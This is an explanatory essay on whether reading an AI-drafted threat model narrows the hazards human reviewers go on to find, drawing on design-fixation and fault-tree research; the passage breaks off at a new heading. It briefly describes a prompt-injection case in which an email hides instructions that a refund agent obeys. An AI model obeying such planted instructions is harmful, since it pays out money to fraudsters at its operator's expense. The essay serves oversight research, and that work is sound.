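# Does showing overseers an AI-drafted threat model narrow the hazards they go on to find?

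## What does it mean for a draft to narrow the search for hazards?

Hazard analysis means listing, before a system goes into use, the ways it could do harm. A hazard is a condition or course of events that could lead to harm, such as a valve that can stick or an AI agent that obeys instructions a stranger has hidden in an email. The work is slow, but large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can now draft the list in minutes. A person then reads the draft, corrects it and adds what is missing. Reading it may make that person worse at noticing what is missing, because the draft has already given them an idea of what a hazard in this system looks like.

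*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind. It follows Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for looking for unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. An engineer supplies a description of the system. The language model then writes the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and a control structure, which is a map of what controls what. For every control action, the tool creates four slots, one for each way an action can be unsafe under STPA, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. In trials with models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system.

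The slots ensure that every listed action is examined. But a controller that the model left out of the control structure gets no slots, so the engineer has to notice that it is missing. *TRACE* (2026), a threat-modelling method for organisations that run largely on cloud services, therefore treats AI output as "candidate analysis" until a person has reviewed it.

### The documents under review

An overseer is a person responsible for judging whether an AI system is safe, and a reviewer is an overseer working on a particular document. Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds.

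A threat model is a written account of which harms could occur, who or what could cause them, and how. For example, an entry might say that a fraudster sends an email containing hidden instructions, a company's AI agent follows them, and the company pays out money it does not owe. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use the term mainly where an adversary intends the harm. AI companies use it more loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as common threat models, and automated research could go wrong without anyone intending it.

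A risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe each already identified harm is. For example, it might estimate that the hidden-instruction fraud would happen once a month and cost $500 each time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the refund agent, the argument might be that refunds under $50 are safe to automate because a separate program blocks anything larger, and the evidence might be logs of 10,000 failed attempts to bypass the block. An evaluation plan lists the tests to run on a system and the hazards each test is meant to reveal. One test might send the agent 200 emails with hidden instructions to find out how often it obeys them.

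A hazard missing from the threat model tends to be missing from later safety work too. If the draft omits the risk that the agent will wrongly refuse refunds to customers who write poor English, for instance, the risk analysis will give that hazard no likelihood, the evaluation plan will have no test for it, and the safety case can look complete without it. Touzet and colleagues warn that safety cases are not intended to provide a comprehensive set of scenarios and so cannot replace the work of building one. Even a careful follow-up may stay within the original threat model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), for example, recommends that AI companies try the method by picking one threat model of concern and asking one or two people to cover the hazards associated with it. Some developers plan for a wider search. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers'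 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides for workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios.

### Fixation, anchoring and automation bias

Psychologists have described several tendencies that could make a reader of the draft miss things, and each would show itself in different behaviour.

Design fixation is the tendency to reuse features of an example one has seen and to explore fewer alternatives. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), examples activate mental schemas, which are ready patterns of what an answer looks like, and people then search within those patterns. A fixated reviewer keeps adding entries, but they resemble the draft. If the draft is about fraudsters who use emails, the reviewer adds fraudsters who use attachments or calendar invitations, but never thinks of wrongly refused refunds.

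Anchoring is the influence of a first answer or figure on later judgement. Its clearest effect is on ratings. For example, a reviewer who would have rated the fraud "critical" unaided raises the draft's "low" only to "medium". Anchoring might also affect the length of the list. If the draft has thirty hazards, that looks like roughly the right number, so the reviewer adds three or four and stops.

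Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output, including failing to look for what the machine did not flag. A reviewer with this bias checks the thirty entries, perhaps carefully, but searches little beyond them. The bias can also lead the reviewer to keep a false entry because an AI wrote it.

An experimenter could partly separate these effects. Putting a human expert's name on the same draft should weaken automation bias but leave fixation and anchoring roughly unchanged. Sorting the reviewer's additions by category would also help, since fixation should draw them towards the draft's own categories, while a reviewer who stopped early should miss hazards in every category.

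Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models the same situation for safety engineers and distinguishes two ways a hazard can be left out. An engineer may never think of the hazard because the draft has framed the scope of the search, or may think of it and then drop it because the AI did not list it. The final document looks the same in both cases, so only the engineer's notes, or a recording of the engineer thinking aloud, could tell them apart. Siddique also includes a cause unrelated to the engineer's psychology, which is that managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the review. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort verifying the draft, but this is a modelling assumption that is not based on any measurement in hazard analysis.

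A draft can also prompt an idea that the reader would not otherwise have had. *Privy* (2025) describes a tool that drafts privacy risks for people designing AI products. One participant read the AI's suggestions about unintended uses and came up with another, in which a user excludes a group from a post and forgets that somebody else may share it with that group. Other participants accepted the AI's text unchanged, and some worried that it would bias their thinking.

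### Coverage, detection and narrowing

A draft narrows the search if seeing it causes a reviewer to find a smaller share of the real hazards that the draft does not list. These are off-draft hazards, and the share of them that a reviewer finds is the off-draft detection rate. Coverage is the share of all real hazards that appear in the final list, which is also how Siddique defines the quality of an analysis.

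These measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a system has 50 real hazards, and an AI's draft lists 30 of them with no false entries. The other 20 are off-draft hazards.

| Who does what | Found among the 30 listed | Found among the 20 off-draft | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with no reviewer | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60% |
| Person alone | 18 | 8 | 26 | 52% |
| Person reads the draft first, then adds | 30 | 4 | 34 | 68% |
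| Person lists first, then combines with the draft | 30 | 8 | 38 | 76% |

Working alone, the person has an off-draft detection rate of 8 in 20, or 40 per cent. After reading the draft the rate is 4 in 20, or 20 per cent. The draft has narrowed the search by half. It has also raised the total from 26 to 34, because it supplied 12 hazards that the person would have missed and cost only 4 that the person would have found. (With a much shorter draft, the same narrowing could leave the total lower than the person's own.)

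For somebody who already has the AI, the gap between 34 and 38 probably matters more. Both lists use the same draft and the same person, so the four missing hazards were missed because of the order in which the work was done. But the figure of 38 assumes that the person keeps all eight of those discoveries after learning that the AI listed none of them.

The usual argument for pairing people with AI does not account for narrowing. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a hazard goes undetected only when the human and the AI both miss it. If the person finds 80 per cent of hazards and the AI 70 per cent, the paper multiplies the two miss rates, 0.2 × 0.3, to get a joint failure rate of 6 per cent. This is correct only if the two miss hazards independently. In the invented example, the same calculation would give 0.48 × 0.40, or about 19 per cent missed, and so about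 40 hazards found. The combined list has slightly fewer, 38, because the person and the AI both do better on the same 30 hazards. The list made after reading the draft has only 34. The paper does favour an AI that audits at the same time as the human, and independence is easier to defend in that case than when the human reads the AI's draft first.

### Severity, breadth and overlap

Losing four hazards out of 50 could be trivial or disastrous, depending on which four. A simple count gives a misspelt warning label the same weight as a fatal failure. Weighting hazards by severity helps, but the weights depend on the setting. In Siddique's example, an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot has low severity in a supervised factory cell, high severity in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical severity in the home of a person with dementia who may not react to a warning. Reviewers therefore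 need to know the intended use before anyone can compare their lists.

Counts also depend on what the scorer accepts as one hazard, since a reviewer can split a single problem into three entries. *Beyond Automation* (2026) is an experiment in which 40 people looked for security weaknesses in a computer environment, with or without a language model. It addressed both difficulties by using consistent criteria for distinct findings and a standardised severity score.

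A longer list of hazards is not necessarily a more original one. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran workshops in which teams considered subjects including a companion chatbot. Teams with an AI tool produced 96 risks for the chatbot, and teams without one produced 80. Expert raters judged the AI-assisted teams' risks somewhat more severe, at 3.56 against 3.30 on a five-point scale, but found no reliable difference in novelty. Some of the assisted teams' ideas came directly from the AI, so the larger count does not by itself show that the people found more.

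Breadth is how many categories a list covers and how evenly it covers them. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people to name harms that health-care AI might cause. People who had first read AI-written stories about such systems spread their answers fairly evenly over 17 types of harm, while 79.1 per cent of the answers from people who had read no stories concerned privacy and well-being. So reading AI text can widen a search. But it seems relevant that readers of a story see a system in use and have to name the harms themselves, whereas a threat model lists them.

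The starting list can also shift attention between categories while the total rises. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, gave 11 teams of young chatbot users a set of risks to build on. Five teams received risks written by AI practitioners, and six received risks from a network of AI agents. The teams given the AI's risks went on to list 21.1 each on average, against 15.6 for the other teams. They listed more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4) and more failures of the AI system itself (3.5 against none), but slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 against 1.5). With so few teams, the last gap may be chance, but a reviewer worried mainly about security would still want to see it, and it isn't visible in the total.

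When there is more than one reviewer, it matters how much their findings overlap. Suppose two people work alone on the invented system and each finds 8 of the 20 off-draft hazards, independently and with every hazard equally likely. Together they should find about 13. If both read the draft first and each finds only 4, they should find about 7 together under the same assumptions. But if the draft leads both of them to the same 4, they find only 4 together, and a study that measured each reviewer separately would miss the drop from 7 to 4.

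### How to make a fair comparison

People who are given the draft and asked for "additional" hazards would list fewer than people who start from a blank page, even if the draft had no effect on their thinking. Comparing the two counts is an obvious test, but it can't show by itself that the search has narrowed. In the invented example, the person working alone lists 26 hazards. If the draft caused no fixation, the same person would think of the same 26 after reading it. Eighteen of them are already in the draft, so only 8 would count as additional, a drop of 69 per cent.

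A fair test compares how many of the hazards omitted from the draft are found by people who have read it and by people who have not. The experimenter settles the full list of real hazards beforehand, marks those the draft omits, and counts only these. In the example, the person working alone finds 8 of the 20 omitted hazards, and this is compared with how many of the same 20 the reader of the draft finds. Comparing the reader's success on omitted hazards with their success on listed ones would be misleading, because the hazards an AI omits may be harder to find. Even without seeing a draft, the person in the example finds 60 per cent of the listed hazards and 40 per cent of the omitted ones.

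Both groups also need the same total time and the same instruction to find every hazard in the system. Readers of the draft save time by not having to write out its thirty entries, but spend some of that time checking them. Giving both groups equal time lets both effects count as they would in practice. The study also needs random assignment and a scorer who does not know which group wrote an entry. Long, detailed entries in the draft could also affect the comparison, because readers may write at similar length and have time for fewer hazards.

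The full list of hazards is hard to settle because, as Siddique points out, nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis contains every failure that could lead to harm. Experimenters can get around this by planting defects. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 students inspect two software specifications, one with 21 known flaws and the other with 19. Each student used ChatGPT for one document but not the other. Detection accuracy was lower with ChatGPT, and since the flaws were the same in both conditions, a request for "additional" items cannot explain the drop. However, the students were novices, and they consulted a chatbot as they worked rather than reading a finished draft. The overall accuracy score also combines flaws that ChatGPT caught with flaws that it missed, so it does not show how often students found the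 flaws ChatGPT missed.

### Direct and indirect evidence

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have applied this test to AI-drafted threat models. Siddique calls for controlled studies of safety engineers working under different arrangements with AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that automated monitors inside AI companies check most of what AI agents do in research and development and pass possible problems to human reviewers, but that nobody has run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of those reviewers.

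The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people look for risks or defects with AI help. Zhou and colleagues gave every team one of two starting lists, so their experiment cannot show how either list affected the search compared with having no list. Govers and colleagues included teams without AI, but their tool offered hints on request, so a team could do its own thinking before asking. Experiments on designers who see an example solution, and on people who search for hazards with a ready-made list, come closer to isolating the effect of seeing something first. They are still only analogies, because people may trust a sketch or a printed checklist less than they trust an AI. Researchers can use mathematical models such as Siddique's to calculate how a given amount of narrowing would affect coverage, but they need experiments to measure that amount.

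## What happens to people's ideas after they see an example?

Most of the evidence on how seeing a solution affects people's thinking comes from experiments on invention. Experimenters set a design problem, show some participants an example solution, and ask everyone for as many ideas as possible. Those who saw the example tend to repeat parts of it, even parts that do not work. For someone reviewing a threat model, it matters more whether people also come up with fewer ideas of the kinds the example leaves out. The evidence for that is weaker, partly because some researchers have scored their results in a way that exaggerates the effect.

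### Copying a flawed drawing

David Jansson and Steven Smith reported the first of these experiments in 1991. According to *Where next for fixation* (2017), their participants designed a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind cooks or a coffee cup that would not spill. All of them had the written problem, and some also had a drawing of a possible solution. The experimenters passed the drawing off as a guide to the format they wanted (Condoor and LaVoie, *Design Fixation*, 2007).

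The groups were small. The figures here come from 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), a user's outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site, so they are only a rough guide. The outline lists 31 students for the measuring cup experiment, 16 of whom were given the drawing, and 13 professional engineers for a later experiment. According to the outline, Jansson and Smith measured the coffee cup results by counting the designs, those that would leak, and those with straws or mouthpieces.

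People who had seen a drawing, including the professional engineers, used its features in their own designs more often than people who had not, even features that did not suit the written problem. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) reports that people copied a feature even when the instructions told them not to use it.

The drawing of the measuring cup also lacked a device to deal with overflow, which the task called for. Smith and colleagues say that people who had seen the drawing tended to leave the device out of their own cups. Of all the results on design fixation, this is the closest to a reviewer missing a hazard because the draft omits it. But Smith and colleagues mention the finding in a single sentence and do not say how often people included the device when they had seen no drawing. The finding also concerns only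 one missing part in one kitchen tool, so it can suggest that people carry over an example's omissions but can't show how often they do.

### Toys and imaginary creatures

People in the 1991 experiments might have copied the drawing because it was the only workable solution they could think of. Smith and colleagues removed that possibility by giving psychology students a task with no problem to solve. The students had 20 minutes to draw as many new toys as they could, or as many new creatures for an uninhabited, Earth-like planet. Some first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, which the experimenters then took away. The example toys all had a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail.

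The experimenters calculated the share of each student's designs that had each of the three features, then averaged the three shares. The table gives the group averages for the toys in the first experiment and for the creatures in all three experiments, which had 94, 91 and 80 participants.

| Experiment and task | Students who saw no examples | Students who saw examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: toys | 22% | 35% |
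| 1: creatures | 11% | 24% |
| 2: creatures, examples shown just before | 19% | 42% |
| 2: creatures, examples shown 23 minutes before | 10% | 26% |
| 3: creatures, ordinary instructions | 16% | 25% |
| 3: creatures, "as different as possible" | 16% | 33% |
| 3: creatures, "ideas like these" | 16% | 44% |

The 23-minute delay in the second experiment seems to have made little difference. A smaller share of the creatures students drew after the delay resembled the examples, but that share also fell among students who had seen no examples and drew creatures as their second task.

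In the third experiment, the experimenters warned one group that such examples restrict creativity and asked for ideas as different from them as possible. These students still used the examples' features more than students who had seen no examples, and no less than students who had seen them without a warning (33 against 25 per cent, a gap that could be chance). Asking for ideas like the examples did increase use of their features, which suggests that students with ordinary instructions had not been trying to imitate them. The basic effect of seeing examples was only marginal in this experiment (25 against 16 per cent), but Ward, Patterson and colleagues (2002) list several other studies in which people copied recent examples despite instructions not to, in tasks that included inventing carpets and names for new categories.

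In all three experiments, students who had seen examples drew about as many designs as students who had not, with group averages between 2.6 and 4.1. But in the first experiment, 37 per cent of the creatures drawn by students who had seen examples had a tail, against 15 per cent of those drawn by the others. Students who had seen examples therefore had fewer ideas outside the pattern of the examples, drawing roughly 1.9 tailless creatures each compared with 2.5. This comparison applies the same rule to both groups, unlike a count of "additional" ideas. However, a creature with a tail can be new in every other respect, and a missing tailless creature doesn't matter in the way that a missed hazard matters to an overseer.

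### When the effect does not appear

Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that earlier attempts to repeat the 1991 result had largely failed, and that some of the apparent fixation was closely related to people's familiarity with existing products. If most bicycle racks on sale look like the one in the drawing, people will draw that kind of rack whether or not they have seen the drawing.

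They therefore chose a problem that controlled for familiarity. Participants came from either the original participants' discipline or a different one, and saw either the original picture or a new one. Clear fixation appeared only when both the discipline and the picture matched the original experiment. The new picture had no effect on designers from any discipline. According to Condoor and LaVoie, the failures involved architecture and industrial design students early in their training, and the success came with advanced mechanical engineering students.

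*Design and other types of fixation* (Purcell and Gero, 1996) reviewed this series of experiments. The explanation that emerged is that an example fixates people when it uses principles from their own field. A mechanical engineer sees a familiar mechanism in the drawing and starts working with it, while an industrial designer may see only a clumsy object. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) adds that the designers in these studies mostly copied abstract principles rather than the picture's physical details.

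If reviewers behave the same way, expertise may not stop a draft from narrowing their ideas. A security engineer who reads a draft about hidden instructions in emails will recognise each attack and may go on to think of similar ones. Somebody who handles customer complaints would find the same entries unfamiliar and might think first of wrongly refused refunds. This is speculative, but if it is right, a study of one profession could find a large effect or none, depending on whether the draft uses that profession's terms.

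### Teachers of design

Knowing about fixation does not seem to prevent it. *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment at a workshop for people who teach or study engineering design. Most were university faculty, and 64 per cent had worked in industry for at least a year. They had 45 minutes to design a machine that shells peanuts without electricity, with a prize for the most solutions.

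Nine people worked from the problem alone. Another 12 also saw a drawing of a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but did not separate them from the nuts. The press was complicated, expensive and likely to damage the peanuts, and everybody in the room had the training to see this. Yet the 12 who saw it produced fewer distinct ideas than the nine who did not, and they used a larger share of the eight design ideas that the drawing contained. They also proposed petrol engines more often. (Ten others saw the press together with material meant to counteract it, and they copied less.)

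Linsey and colleagues also counted how many kinds of energy each person used, from a list of 16 that included wind, animals and falling rainwater. This is their closest measure to the breadth of a hazard list. They consider using fewer kinds of energy one sign of fixation, but the three groups did not differ reliably in how many they used. With nine to twelve people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it does not show whether the drawing narrowed the search or mainly slowed it.

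The designers judged the drawing's effect on them poorly. Those who saw only the press tended to think it had helped. If reviewers are similar, asking them whether an AI's draft limited their thinking won't reveal much.

### Narrower and deeper

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), the fullest summary of this research, is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 43 design studies. People who had seen examples produced more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas fell into fewer categories but were also more novel. The more people copied from the examples, the better their solutions tended to be.

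A narrower search can give more novel ideas. Suppose the task is to water houseplants while the owner is on holiday. Someone with a blank page might list a pump, a dripping bottle, a wick and a helpful neighbour. These ideas span four categories, but none is surprising. Someone who has just seen a device that releases water from melting ice might spend the whole session on ice and come up with three devices that nobody else has thought of. Sio and colleagues suggest roughly this explanation, that an uncommon example may stop people from moving between different parts of the problem and lead them to search one remote part more deeply.

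The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer examples and when the examples were less common. A single uncommon example helped most. This fits earlier work by Perttula and a colleague, who found that people copied most when the examples contained common ideas.

These are good results for a designer, who needs only one product that works. A hazard reviewer has to find all the serious hazards, so three ingenious variations on a fraud do not make up for missing an entire category. Copying does not help a reviewer, since the copied hazard is already on the list. A draft threat model with thirty entries, many of them hazards that most people would list first, is also nearly the opposite of a single uncommon example. A reviewer who reads such a draft may therefore think of fewer categories without finding hazards that are much more novel. The meta-analysis did not test this,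 though, and thirty varied entries could remind a reader of more categories than one sketch does.

### Examples inside and outside the usual solutions

Marine Agogué and colleagues offered a way to predict which examples help. In *The impact of type of examples on originality* (2014), they asked people for ways to drop a hen's egg from ten metres without breaking it. Most people think of cushioning the landing, wrapping the egg or slowing its fall. An example of one of these approaches, such as a parachute, is "restrictive". An example from outside them, such as a trained eagle that catches the egg, is "expansive". People gave less original solutions after seeing the restrictive example and more original ones after seeing the expansive example.

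So people don't necessarily search best without an example. Left alone, most think of ideas like cushions and parachutes, and the example of an eagle can lead them to other kinds. For the refund agent, another fraudulent email would be a restrictive example for most security reviewers, while a customer wrongly refused a refund because of poor English would be an expansive one. A draft that included the second example might prompt a reviewer to think of other customers whom the agent treats unfairly.

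This is hard to apply to safety work for two reasons. First, to choose an example from outside the hazards reviewers usually list, someone has to know what those hazards are. Second, originality means rarity, which is a poor guide to whether a hazard is real. For example, training an eagle is an original way to protect an egg, but hardly anyone who needed to protect one would do it.

### Blocking, conformity and sampling

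Psychologists first looked to older work on problem solving to explain design fixation. *The impact of examples on creative design* recounts an experiment in which people had to use a box as a platform. When the box was full of tacks, adults saw it as a container and did not think of standing anything on it. This failure to see an unusual use for a familiar object is called functional fixedness. Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that it explains design fixation, because designers can usually solve the problem by using objects in ordinary ways, and the difficulty is in thinking of the objects at all.

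One possible cause is blocking, in which some memories get in the way of others. Suppose people memorise 20 animals and later try to recall them. Half get a blank sheet, and half get a sheet with ten of the animals printed on it. Those with the printed names recall fewer of the other ten than those with the blank sheet, even though the names might be expected to jog their memory. This is known as part-list cueing. A common explanation is that the printed names come to mind first when people search for the others, and become easier to recall each time, so people keep returning to them until they give up. In the same way, a reviewer who asks what else could go wrong with the refund agent may keep returning to the hidden-instruction fraud.

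Smith and colleagues regard their example creatures as similar to the printed names. The comparison is imperfect because people in the memory experiments have learned a fixed list, while a reviewer partly recalls hazards and partly works them out. Another objection, from Perttula and Liikkanen, is that experimenters choose their examples more or less arbitrarily, so there is little reason to expect the examples to be stronger in memory than everything else the designer knows. They think it more likely that an example changes how people understand the problem, so that people look for answers in only one part of it. If so, showing two or more dissimilar examples should be enough to prevent this narrowing.

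With conformity, an example shapes people's new ideas without their noticing. Someone inventing a creature starts from a rough idea of what such a creature is like. If the last three creatures they saw had tails, that idea includes a tail, so they draw one. People can also pick up a theme from examples. When Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed people examples whose shared features all had to do with hostility, the participants' own creatures had hostile features that appeared in none of the examples. A reviewer affected in this way would keep adding new kinds of attacker and feel that the search was going well.

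However, some copying is deliberate. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that a designer with a new way to store water still needs to move it to the plant, and may borrow the example's pump to complete the device. Calling this borrowing fixation would be a mistake. Youmans and Arciszewski (2014), in *Design fixation*, likewise distinguish unconscious adherence to an earlier design from deliberate resistance to new ideas.

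Sampling can lower the count without changing how anyone thinks. People usually come up with the easiest ideas first and unusual ones later. If the example already contains the easy ideas, people who see it get no credit for them, while everyone else does. This is how the person in the earlier invented case went from 26 hazards to 8 "additional" ones without any fixation.

### Telling the explanations apart

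The three explanations predict different results if the experimenter separately counts how often people's ideas resemble the example and how many of their ideas fall in categories the example lacks. The second count must use the same categories for everybody.

| Explanation | Ideas that resemble the example | Ideas in categories the example lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | No particular rise | Fewer |
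| Conformity | More | Fewer, if lookalikes take up the time |
| Sampling | No rise | No change |

Only blocking and conformity would make a reviewer find a smaller share of the hazards missing from the draft. Sampling would be harmless in a safety review, because the easy hazards are in the draft and will reach the final list anyway.

Perttula and Liikkanen tried to separate conformity from sampling by having 16 mechanical engineering students think aloud while spending 20 minutes designing automatic watering devices for houseplants. Eight of the students could see four dissimilar examples throughout and were told not to replicate them. The experimenters divided each device into four parts (water source, flow control, water transport and energy source) and sorted the solutions for each part into categories. They reasoned that conformity should produce more solutions from the examples' categories,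 while sampling should reduce the number of new categories without that increase.

The students who saw examples had 9.4 ideas on average, and those who didn't had 8.8. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they used the examples' categories. But the students who saw examples covered only 6.0 new categories, compared with 13.0 for the others. Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that sampling caused this difference.

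Most of that gap probably comes from the scoring. The two groups covered almost the same number of categories, 12.9 with examples and 13.0 without. The experimenters then subtracted the examples' categories from the first group's total but subtracted nothing from the second's, because those students had seen no examples. Yet those students had thought of many of the same solutions themselves. Assuming that each idea has one solution for each of the four parts, the published frequencies imply that about 70 per cent of each group's solutions were in the examples' categories. If the students without examples also covered about seven of those categories, each group covered about six others.

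When both groups are scored the same way, the study gives no sign that the examples narrowed the search. This supports the conclusion that the students did not conform to the examples, although groups of eight are far too small to rule out a moderate effect. The recordings also showed that the examples helped. Of the 47 new solutions in the group that had examples, 13 came just after a student referred to a particular one.

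Perttula and Liikkanen describe another experiment in which half the participants had examples from the start and half received them after 20 minutes. The first group covered fewer categories, not counting the categories in the examples. But this too may reflect the arithmetic of sampling, since the second group had 20 minutes to write down the obvious ideas themselves.

A decisive experiment would be larger and would use the scoring method from part-list cueing, where both groups try to recall the same ten unprinted animals. Recordings of people thinking aloud would help show whether those who missed an idea kept returning to the example or spent the time on variations of it.

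### From inventing to reviewing

How long people spend on each idea also affects the counts. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) reanalysed three experiments to test whether a detailed example makes people draw in more detail. In one of them, 55 first-year engineering students had ten minutes to think of ways a growing person could avoid needing a series of larger bicycles, and about half saw an annotated sketch of a modular bicycle. In two of the three experiments, people who saw an example had fewer ideas than those who didn't, but they elaborated their ideas more and described fewer of them in words alone. So the peanut-sheller designers who saw the press may have had fewer ideas partly because they spent longer on each drawing.

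People can also fixate without seeing an example. Condoor and LaVoie asked students and practising engineers to design toys for blind children, without showing them any toys. In the preliminary results, every toy required the use of hands, and nobody considered voice control. One engineer began by listing the five senses and crossing out sight, then produced six designs that were closer to games than to toys. The last "toy" she remembered playing with was Monopoly. There was no comparison group, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an unaided reviewer may also be following a pattern set by the last system they examined or the last accident they read about.

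Most participants in this research were students, and they worked for between ten minutes and an hour. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest that the effect may be strongest at the beginning and fade as people work, since their own students had about nine ideas each and showed no extra copying, while people in earlier studies had only three or four. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a reviewer who spends three days on a safety case would leave the draft's framing behind or keep working within it.

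The examples were mostly pictures, whereas a threat model is text. *Idea fixation in design* notes that Purcell and Gero used written instructions as well as pictures in one experiment, but did not explicitly discuss how the effects of the two might differ. According to Cambridge Network's *Thinking inside the box*, researchers know little about fixation in professional projects with conflicting objectives, long timescales and experienced teams, which would describe many safety reviews.

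## Do ready-made hazard lists narrow the search?

In design experiments, reusing parts of an example counts as a sign of fixation, but a hazard reviewer should keep every real hazard on a ready-made list. To test for fixation in hazard finding, researchers therefore have to check whether reviewers still find the hazards that the list omits.

People who work without a list also miss a great deal. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) cite research in which people on flood plains expected future floods to resemble the ones they had lived through. Lists are meant to supply what people have not experienced or learned. According to *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (2015), a study of air traffic management professionals, industrial methods for assessing security risks come with catalogues of threats to make up for a lack of security expertise.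 A catalogue can help someone who would otherwise think of few hazards, but it may also stop that person from finding hazards it leaves out.

### A fault tree with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein call these diagrams essential for analysing how complex systems can fail. They wanted to know whether people notice when a tree is incomplete.

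The experiment used a tree of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some college students saw the whole tree, while others saw a version with three of the named branches removed. All of them estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

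Students who saw the whole tree put 7.8 failures under "all other problems" and a total of 39 under starting system, ignition system and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put only 14. The table gives the results that Slovic and colleagues report for this second group, for students whose tree lacked the other three branches instead, and for professional car mechanics. The last column is calculated from the reported figures.

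| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the missing branches | "Other" as people estimated it | Share of the missing failures moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

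The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing failures to "all other problems", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that expertise gave some protection. Still, the mechanics overlooked more than half of the missing failures, even though they repair ignition systems for a living.

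People attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, for example, the students' estimate for the battery rose from 26 to 43. A second study repeated these results and found that people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. If the same thing happens in a safety review, a draft that omits many hazards could make the system look safer.

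The experiment measures how much people believe a list leaves out, not how well they find hazards, because nobody asked the students to name the missing causes. A student who put only 14 of 100 failures under "all other problems" might have thought of the ignition system right away if asked what else could go wrong. Still, this belief probably affects how hard people search, since someone who thinks the list omits the causes of 14 failures has less reason to keep looking than someone who thinks it omits the causes of 47.

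### Why people underestimate what is missing

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge causes by how easily they come to mind, and causes missing from the tree come to mind less easily. Ambiguity means that people are unsure where a cause belongs. For example, someone who remembers a corroded cable might count it under "battery" when the branch for the starting system is missing. Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the tree was and separately observed which causes people could generate.

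The explanations would have different consequences for a hazard reviewer. If the missing causes do not come to mind, the reviewer will not add them. If the reviewer has filed them under another heading, they are not lost. If the reviewer trusts the list's author too much and that author is an AI, the effect is close to automation bias.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) proposes another explanation, which doesn't involve memory or trust: people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. In its five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed some. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a 2003 experiment on the same bias and supports the effect, but found that it depends more on context than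 expected.

A pull towards equal shares probably contributed to the car results, but it cannot explain all of them. The pruned trees had four branches, so someone dividing 100 failures equally would have put 25 under "all other problems". A pull towards equality could therefore lower the estimate from the correct figure of 47 or 61 to 25, but no further. The two groups of students gave 14 and 22.7, and the mechanics gave 21.5, all below 25. People seem to have treated the vague branch as smaller than an ordinary one.

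This fits *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes. Listing the ways something could happen makes it seem more likely. An "all other problems" branch can include ignition faults, but it doesn't remind people of a worn spark plug. In tests of the theory, people's estimates for the parts added up to more than their estimate for the whole, and the excess was larger when they judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. People in the car experiment estimated frequencies, so a risk analysis that uses probabilities might distort estimates more.

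### Cancers that the computer did not mark

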